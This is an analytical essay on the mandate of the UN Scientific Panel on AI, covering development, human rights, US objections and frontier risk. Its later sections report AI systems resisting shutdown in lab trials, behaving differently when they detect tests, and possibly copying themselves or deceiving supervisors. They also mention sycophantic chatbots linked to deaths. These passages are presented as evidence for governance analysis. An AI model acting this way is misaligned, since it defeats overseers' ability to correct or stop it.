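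Even so, there is a decent argument for it, based on the help that already exists. In the resolution, the Assembly told the Dialogue to draw on "existing United Nations and multi-stakeholder mechanisms" for capacity-building, and addressed paragraph 9 to the UN's agencies, funds and programmes. China told the Assembly in February 2026 that it and Zambia had launched a group of friends for AI capacity-building, and that it was running its own cooperation initiative. At the same meeting, the United States described an AI export programme backed by its development finance agencies and dedicated World Bank funds. Countries that want help using AI can therefore turn to several providers, though the help may be inadequate or come with conditions.

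Independent assessments of risk are scarcer. Before the Panel existed, the main international one was the scientific report that Bengio chaired and the British government published. On this view, an extra chapter on risk adds more to what governments know than one on opportunities.

The Panel is also poorly equipped to deliver development help. Just before the Assembly adopted the resolution, the UN Secretariat estimated that part of the new work would cost $12,800 in 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year after that. The estimate excluded travel, and the Secretariat said it could not yet estimate the cost of the meetings. Still, sums of this size would cover little of a training programme.

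The argument conflates helping countries use AI with assessing whether AI helps them. Agencies that run training courses and governments that promote exports are not neutral judges of what the technology achieves. If a company claims that its tutoring program doubles how fast children learn to read, an education minister needs an independent assessment of the evidence as much as she would for a claim that the program is safe. Scarcity is therefore a good reason to keep the Panel out of training and fellowships, but not to keep it from studying benefits.

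This reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. The Panel still has to decide how to divide its experts between reading trials of tutoring software and reading tests of the newest models.

### What the European Union and others wanted instead

Richer countries mostly focused on how the Panel and the Dialogue would be run, rather than on the balance between development and risk. Speaking for the European Union at adoption, Denmark said the bloc's priorities had always been the Panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to companies, researchers and campaigners as well as governments. It called the process "tougher than expected" and said the EU was not entirely satisfied with the text. The United Kingdom likewise spoke about independence, selection on merit and cost, and neither it nor the EU asked for more attention to risk and less to development.

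The public disagreement between the EU and the Group of 77 was therefore largely over who would control the Panel. That question is connected to how much the Panel would cover development, because a Panel run by governments would probably have written more about development than one run by scientists. But a state could easily favour an independent Panel that studied mainly development.

Denmark's use of "capacity" also made compromise easier. It said the Panel and the Dialogue would build states' capacity "by fostering shared knowledge, common understanding, and pooled experiences". In that sense, the Panel builds capacity just by publishing a good report. For the Group of 77, the term also covers training, money and technology. Denmark and the Group of 77 could both accept a resolution that promised to improve capacity-building but did not define the term.

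At adoption, China gave fairly even weight to AI's benefits and risks. It spoke of "unprecedented development opportunities" and of numerous risks, and wanted AI to stay under control. It stressed development more when the Panel was about to start work.

### What paragraph 9 requires of the Panel

Rev 1 removed capacity-building from the Panel's scope clause, and Rev 3 restored it as paragraph 9, a week after Global Partners Digital reported the Group of 77's refusal. The timing suggests a concession to the bloc, but no public document gives the reason.

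Rev 3 of the United Nations text required the Panel to contribute alongside UN agencies, through means that included research and "tailored assistance". Read literally, this gave the Panel some part in delivering that assistance, which is a strange job for a body that reviews scientific literature.

In Rev 4 of the United Nations text, the co-facilitators left both tasks to the agencies and reduced the Panel's duty in Rev 3 to an expectation that its work would be useful to them. Only the paragraph's grammar changed between Rev 4 and the adopted resolution, so if any state tried to restore that duty, it failed.

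Paragraph 9, as adopted, probably does not oblige the Panel to study development. It mostly concerns what others do with the Panel's findings. The duty to study benefits comes from the scope clause, which covers "opportunities" without specifying whose. A report with nothing on opportunities would breach that clause, but a report that covered only hospitals and laboratories in rich countries would still satisfy it. Such a report would disappoint anyone who had relied on paragraph 9, because the agencies would find little in it to use, but an expectation of usefulness does not determine what the Panel must write.

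In paragraph 4, the Assembly set up the Dialogue "with a view to" helping AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and closing digital divides between and within countries. These are aims of the Dialogue only, but they affect the Panel indirectly. The Panel has to present its report at the Dialogue, to an audience that has come partly to discuss development, and its members will presumably want to tell that audience something useful.

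China has read a broader development role into the resolution. The UN transcript *General Assembly* (12 February 2026) records China asking for capacity-building to be a "core issue" for the Panel, and for the Panel's outputs to "fully reflect" research on it. China also said that, in accordance with the resolution, the Panel's research and recommendations should align closely with the 2030 Agenda, the UN plan containing the Sustainable Development Goals. It wanted a focus on poverty reduction, education, health, agriculture and climate change.

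This is reasonable advice about which opportunities to study, and the Panel is free to take it, but it goes too far as a reading of the resolution. Paragraph 9 leaves research on capacity-building to the agencies, the resolution mentions the Sustainable Development Goals only in connection with the Dialogue, and recommendations are hard to reconcile with a non-prescriptive report. The Group of 77 also went beyond the text that day when it said the Panel must provide "impartial and evidence-based advice" aimed at fair access to AI. El Salvador and Estonia, the co-chairs of the 2026 Dialogue, stayed much closer to the text, describing the Panel's job in almost the same words as the scope clause and giving development no special priority.

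Not all developing countries look to the Panel to address AI's development benefits. In June 2026, the UAE aligned itself with the Group of 77 and said that the Panel's planned themes seemed to cover the most pertinent issues well (UAE Mission to the UN, 2026). It named expanding AI's opportunities as one of its priorities for the Dialogue.

Rahimi-Midani complains that the resolution acknowledges gaps in capacity but defers solutions and makes no firm commitments on financing, training or knowledge transfer. That is accurate, and paragraph 9 does not change it. But governments with money and technology would have to make those commitments, and a broader mandate for the Panel would not have produced them.

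### The American objection and the vote of February 2026

The United States joined the consensus in August 2025 and thanked Costa Rica and Spain for guiding the text to consensus. It also recorded several objections and added stronger ones when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members on 12 February 2026.

| American objection | When | What it was aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| The Sustainable Development Goals in paragraph 4 | August 2025 | The purpose of the Dialogue |
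| References to gender in paragraphs 1 and 3 | August 2025 | The make-up of the Panel and its leadership |
| Governments negotiating "common understandings" | August 2025 | The outcome of the Dialogue |
| UN "overreach" | February 2026 | Any UN role in governing AI |
| An opaque and hurried selection | February 2026 | How the UN chose the 40 members |

The United States' objection to the Sustainable Development Goals comes closest to the argument over benefits and risks. The United States said the 2030 Agenda was a form of "soft global governance" incompatible with its sovereignty, and that it would no longer reaffirm the goals as a matter of course. But it was objecting to a UN programme, and did not say the Panel should spend less time on poor countries. It also did not dissociate itself from paragraph 9.

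Objections to the Panel's scope can be separated from objections to any UN role by asking whether different wording would have met them. Deleting the reference to the Sustainable Development Goals would have met the complaint about it. It is hard to think of a change to the scope clause that would have met the objections made in February, because even a Panel that studied only opportunities would have been a UN body working on AI. The American delegate, whom Associated Press identifies as Lauren Lovelace, said that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate" and that her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies.

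She also urged the UN to stick to its core missions and not "regulate or stifle" new technologies. This misdescribed the powers of the Panel, which cannot regulate anything. The United States might reply that scientific findings eventually lead to rules. That is possible, but other governments would have to make those rules.

The American complaints about selection are more specific. Lovelace said that the process lacked adequate consultation with member states and UN agencies, and that governments had too little time to put forward suitable people. According to Guterres, two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, which casts some doubt on the first complaint but does not address the second.

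The American position on the needs of developing countries overlaps with the Group of 77's more than the vote suggests. Lovelace said that the United States wanted countries around the world to benefit from AI, and offered them American hardware, software and finance. The Group of 77 spoke the same afternoon of "technological autonomy", which is hard to reconcile with relying on one exporter. The two sides agreed that countries should gain from AI, but not on who should supply it or whether the UN should have a role.

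The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) lists the United States and Paraguay as voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine as abstaining. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote, and the result does not show why.

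Even the few states that withheld support gave little sign of wanting a different mandate. Ukraine said it supported the Panel but had abstained because one expert, nominated by Russia, was in its view too close to the Russian state. Paraguay and Tunisia did not explain their votes at the meeting. Argentina had dissociated itself from the whole resolution in August, chiefly because it had already rejected the Pact for the Future. It also said that parts of the text did not reflect its priorities on AI, but did not say which.

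The vote was on the list of 40 names, so it did not change the mandate. The appointed members include two Americans, the computer scientist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer.

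## Present harms and human rights

In public, governments argued mostly about development and who would control the Panel. Human rights groups were more worried about the harm AI is already doing to people. They set out their requests in several submissions, chiefly recommendations in February 2025 and a joint letter of 4 April.

A present harm is one that people have already suffered or are suffering now. Examples include discrimination, such as an employer's software ranking women below equally qualified men, and surveillance, such as police using facial recognition to follow a protester across a city. Another is the sexual deepfake, such as a realistic sexual image that a pupil makes from a classmate's photograph using an app. Sonia Livingstone, a member of the Panel who studies children's lives online, said at the Dialogue in July 2026 that up to one child per classroom across 11 countries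 in the Global South reported that AI had been used to make such images of them (Johnson, 2026, *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?*). Chatbots that agree with users too readily are also a present harm. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) quotes the Panel as linking this behaviour to severe mental health incidents, "including documented deaths".

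Harms to workers and the environment are harder to classify as present or future. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* quotes the Panel's warning that AI "risks" displacing workers, and Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* describes data centres that "could" harm nearby communities. Both statements are partly forecasts. A translator who lost her clients to a chatbot last year has already been harmed, but mass unemployment in 2035 is only a possibility.

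### How the evidence differs from evidence about catastrophe

Researchers can study a present harm by counting victims, interviewing them and comparing groups, but the results may be rough. The figure "up to one child per classroom" is the top of a range, not the typical rate, and it depends on what children know and are willing to report. Livingstone also said that reports of AI-generated child abuse material to the American hotline were rising exponentially, but some of that rise could come from better detection. Surveillance is even harder to study, because the police forces and agencies that use it often keep it secret.

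Researchers can't count the victims of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so they test how current systems behave and argue about what more capable ones might do. For example, The Citizen quotes the Panel's finding that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. This is evidence about behaviour, but several more steps separate that behaviour from a disaster. Bengio's claim was fairly careful. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, he said that science could not guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. That statement doesn't estimate how likely the harm is.

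Governments can also correct some present harms after discovering them, whereas a large enough catastrophe may leave little to correct. If a government learns that hiring software discriminates, it can order the company to fix it, which helps later applicants but not those already rejected. The Panel uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the general problem that evidence may arrive too late to inform a decision. The dilemma is worst for catastrophes, but it also affects present harms. A child depicted in a deepfake, for example, needs help before a five-year study could be finished.

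### What the groups asked for

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works on the laws that govern civil society, wrote the February recommendations with Global Partners Digital. Their *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue* (2025) proposed three tasks for the Panel: gathering evidence, benchmarking methods for assessing AI, and writing guidance on human rights impact assessments. These assessments examine whose rights a system could affect and how to prevent the damage.

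They signed the April letter, ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), with five other organisations and three individual experts. The signatories were responding to the zero draft, which had proposed a committee of twenty experts appointed by the Secretary-General and another of forty advisers elected by the General Assembly. They feared that the elected committee could "mediate or neutralise" the experts' findings.

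The table separates requests about the Panel's subject matter from requests about who takes part and how.

| Request | Concerned | Made by | Result in resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of AI's effects in many countries, from the social sciences too | Study | ECNL and Global Partners Digital | Largely possible: the Panel reviews existing research and must be multidisciplinary |
| New benchmarks for auditing AI, and measures of transparency | Study | ECNL and Global Partners Digital | No provision |
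| Guidance on human rights impact assessments | Study | ECNL and Global Partners Digital | No provision |
| A mandate anchored in international human rights law | Study | ARTICLE 19 and co-signatories | Human rights listed for the Dialogue only |
| Human rights expertise on the Panel | Participation | Both | Not named; members need expertise in AI "and related fields" |
| Disclosure of interests throughout a member's term | Participation | Both | Required |
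| An independent committee to oversee selection | Participation | ECNL and Global Partners Digital | In Rev 1 in another form, then dropped |
| A defined role for the UN human rights office | Participation | Both | None |
| Dialogue sessions in Geneva or similar, in place of New York | Participation | ARTICLE 19 and co-signatories | Partly: Geneva in 2026, New York in 2027 |

The April letter was mostly about participation. Its signatories wanted both bodies anchored in human rights law but gave few details about what the Panel should study. They mentioned predictive policing (software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it) and emotion recognition (software that infers feelings from faces or voices), but as subjects for the Dialogue. Access Now's *Oral statement AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025) had also asked for both bodies to centre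 on human rights, arguing that AI creates risks that fall disproportionately on marginalised people.

Disclosure was the groups' clearest success. The zero draft required candidates to disclose their interests at nomination. Rev 2 encouraged them to keep disclosing after appointment, and the resolution requires them to. The public record doesn't show whether the letter caused the change.

The February requests on study went further, and two of them would have been hard to fit into the adopted mandate. A new benchmark would count as new research, and guidelines for impact assessments come close to prescription. The Panel could still compare existing assessment methods, such as the Council of Europe's, which ECNL and Global Partners Digital mention. It could also report any published evidence that assessors find more problems when they interview the people affected.

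### What became of "model biases"

The zero draft included identifying "model biases" in the Panel's task, the only phrase in any version of that task that referred to a specific present harm. The co-facilitators removed it by Rev 1, and the public record doesn't show who wanted this. The ICC had reasonably asked what the phrase meant, since "bias" has several meanings. In statistics, it means any systematic error, such as a weather model always predicting too much rain. In arguments about discrimination, it usually means that a system treats some groups worse than others. A government could also use it to complain that a chatbot's answers reflect foreign political views.

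Even on the reading most favourable to campaigners, the phrase covered only some of their concerns. It applies to hiring software that marks women down. It doesn't obviously apply to accurate facial recognition that police use only in one minority's neighbourhood, because the unfairness comes from where the police use it, not from the model. An app that makes sexual images of anyone equally well isn't biased in this sense, and neither is a data centre that uses up a town's water.

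The deletion therefore limits the Panel less than it seems to. The Panel may still use other people's tests to report on biased models under "risks and impacts", but it is no longer instructed to do so every year. The April signatories didn't ask states to keep the phrase, and Global Partners Digital didn't mention its removal when it criticised Rev 2 in June.

### Where human rights appear

The Panel's own task never included human rights. The UN's Elements Paper placed them among the functions of the Dialogue, which was to explore how AI can contribute to "the promotion and respect of Human Rights". The zero draft kept nearly the same idea. Read literally, this covers AI that supports human rights, such as a chatbot that explains to tenants how to challenge an eviction, but it is a poor fit for harms such as a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition.

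Rev 1 improved the wording. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, it changed the Dialogue's task to discussing measures to respect, protect and promote human rights "in the field of AI", which covers protection from AI as well as benefits from it. Paragraph 4(e) of the adopted United Nations text keeps this broader sense, and 4(f) adds transparency, accountability and human oversight. In June, Global Partners Digital acknowledged some stronger language on human rights but still wanted links to the UN bodies that hold states to account for them.

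The preamble also refers to human rights indirectly, by recalling General Assembly resolution 78/213. The adopted text gives only the resolution's number, but the copy of the zero draft that CCIA marked up gives its title, which refers to the "promotion and protection of human rights" in connection with digital technologies. Recalling the resolution in the preamble gives the Panel no new duty.

### Whether the omission narrows the Panel's scope

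The absence of "human rights" from the Panel's scope clause is weak evidence that the Assembly meant to exclude the subject. The argument for exclusion is that the Assembly mentioned human rights in the paragraph on the Dialogue but not in the one on the Panel, so presumably it wanted the Panel to leave the subject to governments. Lawyers often read texts this way, but the scope clause names no subjects at all, including health, jobs, cybersecurity and catastrophe. If silence excluded a subject, the Panel would have nothing to study.

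The mandate's wording suggests that the Panel may assess harms to human rights. "Risks and impacts" has no qualifier, and a wrongful arrest is an impact in the ordinary sense of the word. The Panel must also be multidisciplinary, which would be a strange requirement for a body that studied only how AI systems work. It reports to a Dialogue whose listed topics include human rights. In the United Nations programme for the Dialogue, 4(e) and 4(f) form their own thematic cluster, and the organisers suggested that Panel members might introduce such discussions. Members would struggle to do that usefully if their report had to avoid human rights.

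The better argument is that nothing guarantees coverage of a subject the clause doesn't name. A Panel of computer scientists, economists and doctors would be multidisciplinary even if it had no expert on discrimination or policing. It could report only on productivity, medicine and cyberattacks, and nobody could show that it had breached the clause. The Panel chose to include human rights and child safety among the seven domains of its first report, but a later Panel could leave them out.

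The omission may affect how the Panel judges evidence more than which subjects it covers. Suppose a city adopts software that reduces wrongful arrests from 100 a year to 80, while wrongful arrests of one small minority rise from 5 to 15. The software is an improvement by the total. An assessor working from human rights law would ask whether the rise amounts to discrimination, and whether the police could get the same benefit in a less harmful way. ECNL and Global Partners Digital wanted the Panel to apply a similar test even to uses of AI that serve development, asking whether AI was the best means and proportionate to the aim. The adopted text allows the Panel to publish both figures, and it should, but does not require it to break the total down by group.

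An explicit human rights mandate also warrants caution. Whether a rise from 5 to 15 violates someone's rights is partly a legal question, and the Panel isn't a court. It can report the numbers and what courts have decided in similar cases. If it declared violations on its own authority, governments that disliked the finding could say it had gone beyond science.

Campaigners have since put much of their effort into the Dialogue, where they can cite paragraph 4(e). In May 2026 the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), which includes Global Partners Digital and ECNL, asked for an agenda grounded in human rights law. After the July session, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* included a request that the summary reaffirm the mandate of the UN human rights office.

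### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Some critics worry more about what draws the Panel's attention than about the wording of its mandate. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) bases this argument on the Panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". The Panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor the people who set them. Salvaggio attributes this omission partly to Bengio, whose warnings about human extinction concern systems that behave in ways their designers didn't expect. He argues that when people focus on what a system might do, they stop asking who built it to do that.

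The remedy for a present harm depends on how the harm is described. "A chatbot encouraged a suicidal man" sounds like an accident, whereas "a company released a chatbot that it had trained to please its users" names a company that could have acted differently.

I think the point about language is a good one, but the explanation is weaker.

Salvaggio's own comparison shows that the OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023, before the Panel existed, so Bengio can't be responsible for that change. A definition also doesn't show that the Panel gave present harms less space, and Salvaggio quotes a sentence in which the Panel blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions".

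If anything, the Panel's working rules probably favour present harms. The Panel must rely on existing research, and there is more research on harms that have already happened than on possible disasters. According to The National, Ressa said the Panel also required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding. That should exclude many claims about catastrophe, on which experts disagree sharply. It could also exclude harms to small or little-studied groups. This is one reason to prefer the advice of ECNL and Global Partners Digital, who wanted the Panel to report disagreements openly rather than aim for consensus.

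The usual reply to the crowding-out argument is that both kinds of harm need evidence from people who don't work for the companies. Before the Panel existed, researchers at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden came close to this position in *Submission to the United Nations* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a single panel to write both in-depth studies of bias and misinformation and rapid briefings on "breakthroughs in general AI". In July 2026, two of those researchers, Virginia Dignum and Jason Tucker, and three others from the lab argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the Panel's value comes from its independence. ECNL and Global Partners Digital also drew on work in the safety field, praising the British AI Safety Institute's practice of stating where experts agree and where they don't.

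The reply is strongest for harms that depend on how a model behaves. An outside tester with proper access to a chatbot can check on the same day whether it flatters a user in distress and whether it ignores an instruction to stop. Without that access, she can't check either as well as the company can. But these tests don't measure how many children in a school have appeared in deepfakes, or how much water a data centre takes from a town. Answering those questions takes surveys, meter readings and people who can interpret them, so the Panel would still have to divide its attention between that work and model testing.

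## Frontier capabilities and catastrophic risk

Tests of how a model behaves matter most for the newest systems, because few people have used them yet and there are hardly any effects to measure. The mandate covers these systems, as well as risks that could kill millions of people, because its scope clause refers to "artificial intelligence" of every kind and to "risks" of any severity. But resolution 79/325 does not use the terms "frontier AI" or "catastrophic risk", and nothing obliges the Panel to address either.

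It is less clear what evidence the Panel may use. By Rev 1, the co-facilitators had removed "capabilities" from the scope clause, along with the Elements Paper's horizon scanning and early warnings. If these deletions barred the Panel from assessing what AI systems can do, the Panel could write very little about catastrophes that haven't happened.

### Two readings of the deletion

On the narrow reading, the deletion took capabilities out of the Panel's remit. The argument has four premises:

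- The zero draft listed capabilities beside opportunities, risks and impacts, so the word meant a separate subject.
- The negotiators removed it because they didn't want the Panel to assess that subject.
- When negotiators deliberately remove a subject from a list, it stays out of the adopted text.
- No other word in the clause brings it back.

The claim that capabilities were a separate subject is plausible, since what a system can do is different from the good or harm that results. The claim about motive is much weaker, because the public record gives no reason for the deletion. The same revision removed several other phrases and left the three nouns of the Global Digital Compact, so the co-facilitators may have returned to words that states had already accepted. Supporters of the short list also didn't necessarily object to research on frontier systems. Access Now's *Submission on Independent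 International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked for a narrow mandate on "impacts, risks, and opportunities" so that the Panel would collect evidence and stay out of policy.

The United Nations Elements Paper says the General Assembly had already mandated "impact, risk, opportunity and capability assessments", although the Compact has only the first three. This may have been a slip, but it suggests that in February 2025 the co-facilitators, who wrote the paper, thought the Compact already covered capabilities. If so, they wouldn't have seen a return to its wording as removing a subject. Some delegation could also have spotted the slip and insisted on correcting it, which would support the narrow reading. The published documents don't show which happened.

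Even a deliberate deletion would not settle the matter. Drafts are most useful for interpreting unclear words, and "risks" is fairly clear. States also explicitly excluded military AI but wrote no similar exclusion for capabilities.

The broad reading instead starts from the adopted text, which requires the Panel to assess risks and opportunities. The Panel cannot do that without knowing what AI systems can do. A mandate includes permission to take the steps it requires, so on this reading the Panel may assess capabilities.

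Researchers can assess some risks without assessing capabilities, so the premise that this is impossible is too strong. For example, they can measure how much water a data centre takes from a town without knowing whether its models can write software. But they do need to assess capabilities to assess severe risks from new systems, because there is no record of past harm to use instead. The argument therefore supports a more modest conclusion, that the Panel may assess capabilities as far as a risk or an opportunity depends on them. That would cover testing whether a model can find security flaws in hospital software, but probably not ranking models by their skill at chess.

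A request to assess something ordinarily includes permission to do what the assessment requires. If an airline asks a doctor whether a patient is fit to fly, she may take his blood pressure even though the airline's letter didn't mention it. But this permission can't override other parts of the clause, so the Panel still may not run its own tests of a model, though it may use other people's.

The modest version of the broad reading is better because it relies only on the words that states adopted, whereas the narrow reading depends on a motive that nobody has documented. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) assesses capabilities and makes general-purpose AI its main topic, so the Panel evidently takes the broad view too. A body's own view of its powers isn't conclusive, and governments that disagree can tell the co-chairs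 so in the General Assembly.

### A forecast of capabilities two years ahead

The narrow reading most clearly excludes forecasts of AI capabilities, because a forecast may describe capabilities without addressing any risk or opportunity. Under the broad reading, the Panel may include a forecast when a risk or an opportunity depends on it. For example, a government deciding whether to train more software engineers needs some idea of what AI will be able to do when they graduate.

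The Panel is limited to existing research, but it can still make forecasts by extending published trends. Its preliminary report cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. If a system can complete a one-hour task today, its successor in two years could complete a task of about 11 hours at the slower rate or 64 hours at the faster one. The Panel could publish this range if it explained that the trend might not last and that software tasks may not represent other work.

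The Panel can also compare existing forecasts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, used scenarios and forecasts based on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. They considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. Polling the Panel's 40 members for probabilities would be harder to justify, because it would create new data.

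### Help for novices in making a biological weapon

Researchers can study this risk by comparing novices who use an AI system with similar novices who have only the internet. Suppose 3 of 50 novices complete a difficult laboratory step without the system and 12 of 50 complete it with the system. The difference measures a capability of the system, and it is also the main evidence of how large the risk is. On the narrow reading, the Panel would have to assess the risk while ignoring this evidence, which is hard to reconcile with an instruction to produce scientific assessments.

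Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. The Panel could usefully explain to governments that this is different from showing that the models do provide such help. It could also compare the companies' methods, as far as they have published them.

The military exclusion should not prevent this work, since a novice acting alone is not a military user, though a state weapons programme would be a different case.

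### A system that resists shutdown

Resisting shutdown is partly a tendency, not just a capability. If researchers tell a system that they will switch it off after its task, and it disables the switch in 20 of 100 trials, they have measured a tendency. The deleted word, "capabilities", doesn't obviously describe this result, so the Panel could report it as evidence of risk even on the narrow reading.

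But governments would then want to know whether the system could resist successfully outside the laboratory. That depends on whether it can copy itself to another computer, obtain passwords or deceive the people supervising it, which are all capabilities. Under the narrow reading, the Panel could report that a system tries to stay on but not whether it might succeed, a strange result that the broad reading avoids.

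It has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a system that accepts shutdown in every laboratory trial might behave differently in use. The Panel covered both problems in its preliminary report, but it can't fix this weakness in the trials. It can only explain how much confidence the published trials deserve.

### AI that automates AI research

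An AI system that designs and runs AI experiments is the hardest of these cases to classify. Automated research is neither a benefit nor a harm in itself, because it might bring forward both new medicines and new weapons by speeding up the development of AI systems that help people make them. In its preliminary report, the Panel lists AI development among useful applications, which treats automating it as something like an opportunity. Bengio and colleagues name automated research as a possible cause of the dramatic acceleration in their third scenario.

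On the narrow reading, the Panel could assess the effects of automated research but not how close companies are to achieving it. On the broad reading, it could assess both, but it would have to explain the connection to risk. For that risk to arise, AI would have to do enough of the research to raise the overall pace, and research would then have to move faster than people can test new systems and build safeguards. Either condition might not be met. For example, if experiments depend mainly on scarce computing power, a system that writes experimental code ten times faster may not speed up research much.

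Published evidence is likely to be most limited here, because the research takes place inside a few companies. A company might report that AI wrote most of its code last year, but outsiders would need to know whether its models improved faster as a result. The Panel can't require companies to supply this evidence.

### Horizon scanning and early warning

Horizon scanning means looking systematically for early signs of developments that could matter later. Early warning means telling decision-makers about a danger while they still have time to act.

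Neither task made it into the final text, but the Panel can still do much of the scanning by reading existing research. If it notices that researchers are publishing many more papers on AI systems that run laboratory robots, it can describe the trend and what might follow. This is synthesis, even though the conclusion concerns the future. On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs promises foresight, so Spain, whose ambassador co-facilitated the talks, apparently expected something like this.

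Early warning is more difficult, because it requires speed and some willingness to be wrong. The Panel must follow principles of scientific credibility and rigour, and its co-chair Ressa says it required broad consensus before including a finding. Both requirements reduce the risk of false alarms but make it more likely that warnings will come late.

The annual report is too infrequent to provide adequate warning by itself. According to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, the next one will inform the Dialogue in New York in May 2027, about ten months after the preliminary report. If the length of tasks AI systems can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will increase by a factor of roughly 2.7 to 5.7 in that interval.

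The Panel has two channels that are faster than its annual report. It said in July 2026 that it would update the report during the year and publish thematic briefs on developments "as they arise", so it evidently believes it can publish briefs separately from the report. Its co-chairs also meet the General Assembly up to twice a year. If a company published tests in September showing that its new model could take over a power station's computers, the Panel could issue a brief in October and discuss it with governments at the next session.

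The Panel is free to give early warnings about dangerous test results, but it would first have to learn of them. The United Nations resolution doesn't require companies or governments to report such results to the Panel, and it sets no level of danger at which the Panel must warn anyone. Governments therefore shouldn't rely on the Panel as their only source of warning.

### The Oxford proposal

The proposal by Morse and colleagues, dated 28 April 2025, would have guaranteed frontier risk a place in the Panel's work. The draft still included "capabilities" at that point, but the proposal went well beyond the draft's wording. One of the four working groups they wanted in the resolution would have assessed the capabilities and risks of "advanced AI systems". Besides misuse, malfunction and loss of control, the group might have considered how securely companies deploy their systems and what AI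 developers could learn from risk management in other industries.

One proposal would give each working group 15 to 20 outside experts and have it meet every two weeks. Each group would write a report, update it six months later and issue extra reports on urgent subjects. The groups would also include all credible positions on a question. This would help them report on loss of control over AI, where experts disagree sharply and requiring consensus could leave very little to publish.

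Morse and colleagues proposed barring people with direct ties to industry from the main expert committee but allowing up to three in each working group, because the Panel needed the most up-to-date information. Companies know most about their newest models, but an employee may know about a failure that no outsider has seen and have reason to play it down. Morse and colleagues' proposal to keep such people to a small minority is a reasonable compromise.

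The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) would have vice-chaired the capabilities and risks group on behalf of the wider network of national AI safety institutes. Morse and colleagues cited its experience organising the International AI Safety Report, a separate yearly assessment that Bengio also chairs. They thought the link would keep the two efforts coordinated and make it easier to combine the reports "if so desired". The arrangement would also have put a British government body near the head of the UN's work on risk, which developing countries that wanted more control over the Panel might have been reluctant to accept.

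The plan's main weakness was the power it gave governments, and the adopted arrangement better protects findings about severe risk. Under the proposed two-thirds rule, 27 of the 40 states on the advisory council could have changed a sentence about loss of control in the annual report. Morse and colleagues argued that this power would encourage governments to accept and use the report. But findings about severe risk are uncertain, and some could embarrass the countries where companies build the systems, so governments would have been tempted to soften them.

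The Panel would have difficulty matching the proposed staffing if it set up such a working group itself. Dividing its 40 members evenly among the seven domains of its preliminary report would leave fewer than six people for each. Members can work on several domains and consult outsiders informally, but the United Nations resolution does not provide for appointing another 15 experts to one subject.

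### Other proposals before adoption

Researchers at Oxford and New York University, including the philosopher Toby Ord, had earlier asked the UN to discuss the worst outcomes explicitly. They did so in the Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, a response to the UN AI Advisory Body, whose work preceded the negotiation over the Panel. They objected that the interim report mentioned existential risk only briefly and in a way that invited doubt. They used the term to mean the risk of AI causing human extinction or a similarly bad and irreversible outcome.

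They proposed a detailed study of the subject and crisis exercises in which governments would practise responding to, for instance, an open model that turned out to help people make biological weapons. They also suggested that states agree in advance what they would do if AI crossed certain thresholds of capability or computing power.

Only some of this would suit the Panel. It could summarise the evidence on the risk of human extinction, including experts' disagreement about how likely it is. The signatories wanted the UN to adopt precaution as a principle, but precaution is advice about how to act under uncertainty. Because the Panel is non-prescriptive, it could describe what precaution would involve and what drawbacks it might have, but would have to leave the decision to governments.

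The United Nations collected written submissions on the Panel from 1 to 21 February 2025. During that period, governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. In *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, called for independent experts to assess the risks of autonomous AI. The institute addressed this request to the summit, but the Panel could do part of the work by reviewing other people's tests.

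Some advocacy probably also took place in conversations with diplomats. Digital Watch's profile *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* describes a Geneva think tank that works on frontier AI diplomacy and teaches diplomats and civil servants about the technology's risks. Such conversations leave little evidence in published drafts, so the absence of the word "frontier" from the resolution doesn't show whether anyone asked for it.

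### The International AI Safety Report in 2026

The Panel could instead leave severe risks mainly to the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. That report covers general-purpose AI, so it leaves out many narrower tools, such as those that only scan eyes. Like the Panel's reports, it synthesises existing research and makes no policy recommendations.

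According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first full edition, that January 2025 edition covered systemic risks including job losses, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, environmental damage, loss of privacy and copyright infringement.

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the February 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio said a narrower report would complement other efforts, including the UN Panel.

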